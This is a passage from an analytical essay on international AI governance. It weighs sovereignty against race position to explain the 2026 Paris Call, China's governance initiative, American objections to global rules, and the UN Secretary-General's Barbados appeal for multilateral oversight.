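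Growth and sovereignty can explain that choice, but so can the companies' involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have signed a cap on their own models, and a cap without them would have achieved little. The governments may also have kept the text mild hoping Washington would join later, or they may not fear catastrophe much. The Call is therefore modest evidence for the wider model. A text negotiated by the same governments without the companies would be stronger evidence.

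China did not sign the Call of 2026, although it had signed an earlier declaration at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The earlier declaration dealt largely with access to AI, development, work and the environment. The Call asks for independent evaluation and protected whistleblowers, which a secretive government would find much harder to accept. This fits the expected pattern, but France may not have invited China to sign the Call, and China may have disliked a declaration built around mostly Western companies.

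Britain moved the other way. When Britain and the United States declined to sign in February 2025, USIP (2025) attributed this to their hands-off approach to AI. The British government instead said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain's signature on the Dutch list fits the government's explanation better than USIP's, because the Call is much more specific about dangerous models.

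### China's proposals and American objections

China presents itself as a supporter of international rules on AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 was the first of the proposals that accompany its offers of technology to developing countries. The initiative supports a role for the UN and an equal right for every state to develop AI. It also says suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and it opposes using AI for "intervening in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order".

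A treaty on those terms would place few limits on China at home. An American company would have to follow Chinese content rules in China, and a UN body that respected each country's social system would have no standing to object to those rules. The initiative also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, a description that fits US export controls.

Xi returned to these themes in his keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). His four points were openness and innovation, keeping AI secure and controllable, inclusiveness and learning between civilizations, and better global governance (Gansu provincial government, *Working together to advance AI for the positive*, 2026). Leaders from Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended (Jiemian, *Chair's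 Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026).

Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University, treats the balance between development and security as one of the main dimensions of the conference's statement (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, 2026). The conference was also a trade fair, with more than 1,100 companies and a display of Huawei's computing equipment, according to Fortune (2026).

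The two-factor model can explain part of China's position. A country that is behind benefits if others condemn the leader's export controls, and it gives up less by supporting rules if it expects them to slow the leader most. The wording on internal affairs and social order is harder to explain as a tactic in an AI race. It closely resembles the 2011 code of conduct that China and Russia proposed more than ten years before ChatGPT appeared. Statements of principle are easy to make, but a demand that stays the same while the technology and the rivalry change is probably more than a bargaining position.

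American officials object to international control of AI in principle. At the 2025 Paris summit, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could stifle innovation. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump had also brought technology executives together in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

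Concern for growth can't be the whole explanation, because the US government has been willing to restrict its own companies. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. The government seems to object mainly to restrictions that other countries help decide, which looks like a concern for sovereignty. The United States also rejects the authority of the International Criminal Court, where no technological lead is at stake.

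But the two-factor model makes the same prediction. The country leading the race has strong reason to keep control over whether it slows down, particularly if its rival would have a seat on the body that decided. American policy since 2025 therefore can't show whether sovereignty or the lead matters more. If the United States lost its lead and still refused international oversight, sovereignty would be the better explanation.

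### The UN appeal

At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The earlier summits and the Paris Call had avoided this kind of commitment. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

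The next day he took the appeal to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. He called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries that are held responsible for safety (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The nuclear comparison is the most demanding, because many states let international inspectors into their nuclear plants.

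The Barbados summit also showed what smaller countries want. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants supported an international effort to keep frontier models under human control and asked for regional pools of the processors that run AI. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries.

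A two-factor model would predict only the request for control of frontier models, since Barbados will not win a race to superintelligence. The requests for processors and investment show that growth and independence also matter to these countries. They don't show how much safety the countries would give up for growth or independence, because the countries have not had to choose.

The appeal is less than two weeks old, so it is too early to judge the response. If governments adopt incident reporting and shared computing but reduce independent oversight to voluntary reviews, that will fit the expected pattern again, but distrust will explain it equally well. Negotiators could learn more by offering two forms of oversight, one that covers only the training of frontier models and one that also covers what public chatbots may tell their users. Because chatbot answers have almost no effect on who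 leads in AI, content control would be the most likely reason if China accepted the first form and refused the second.
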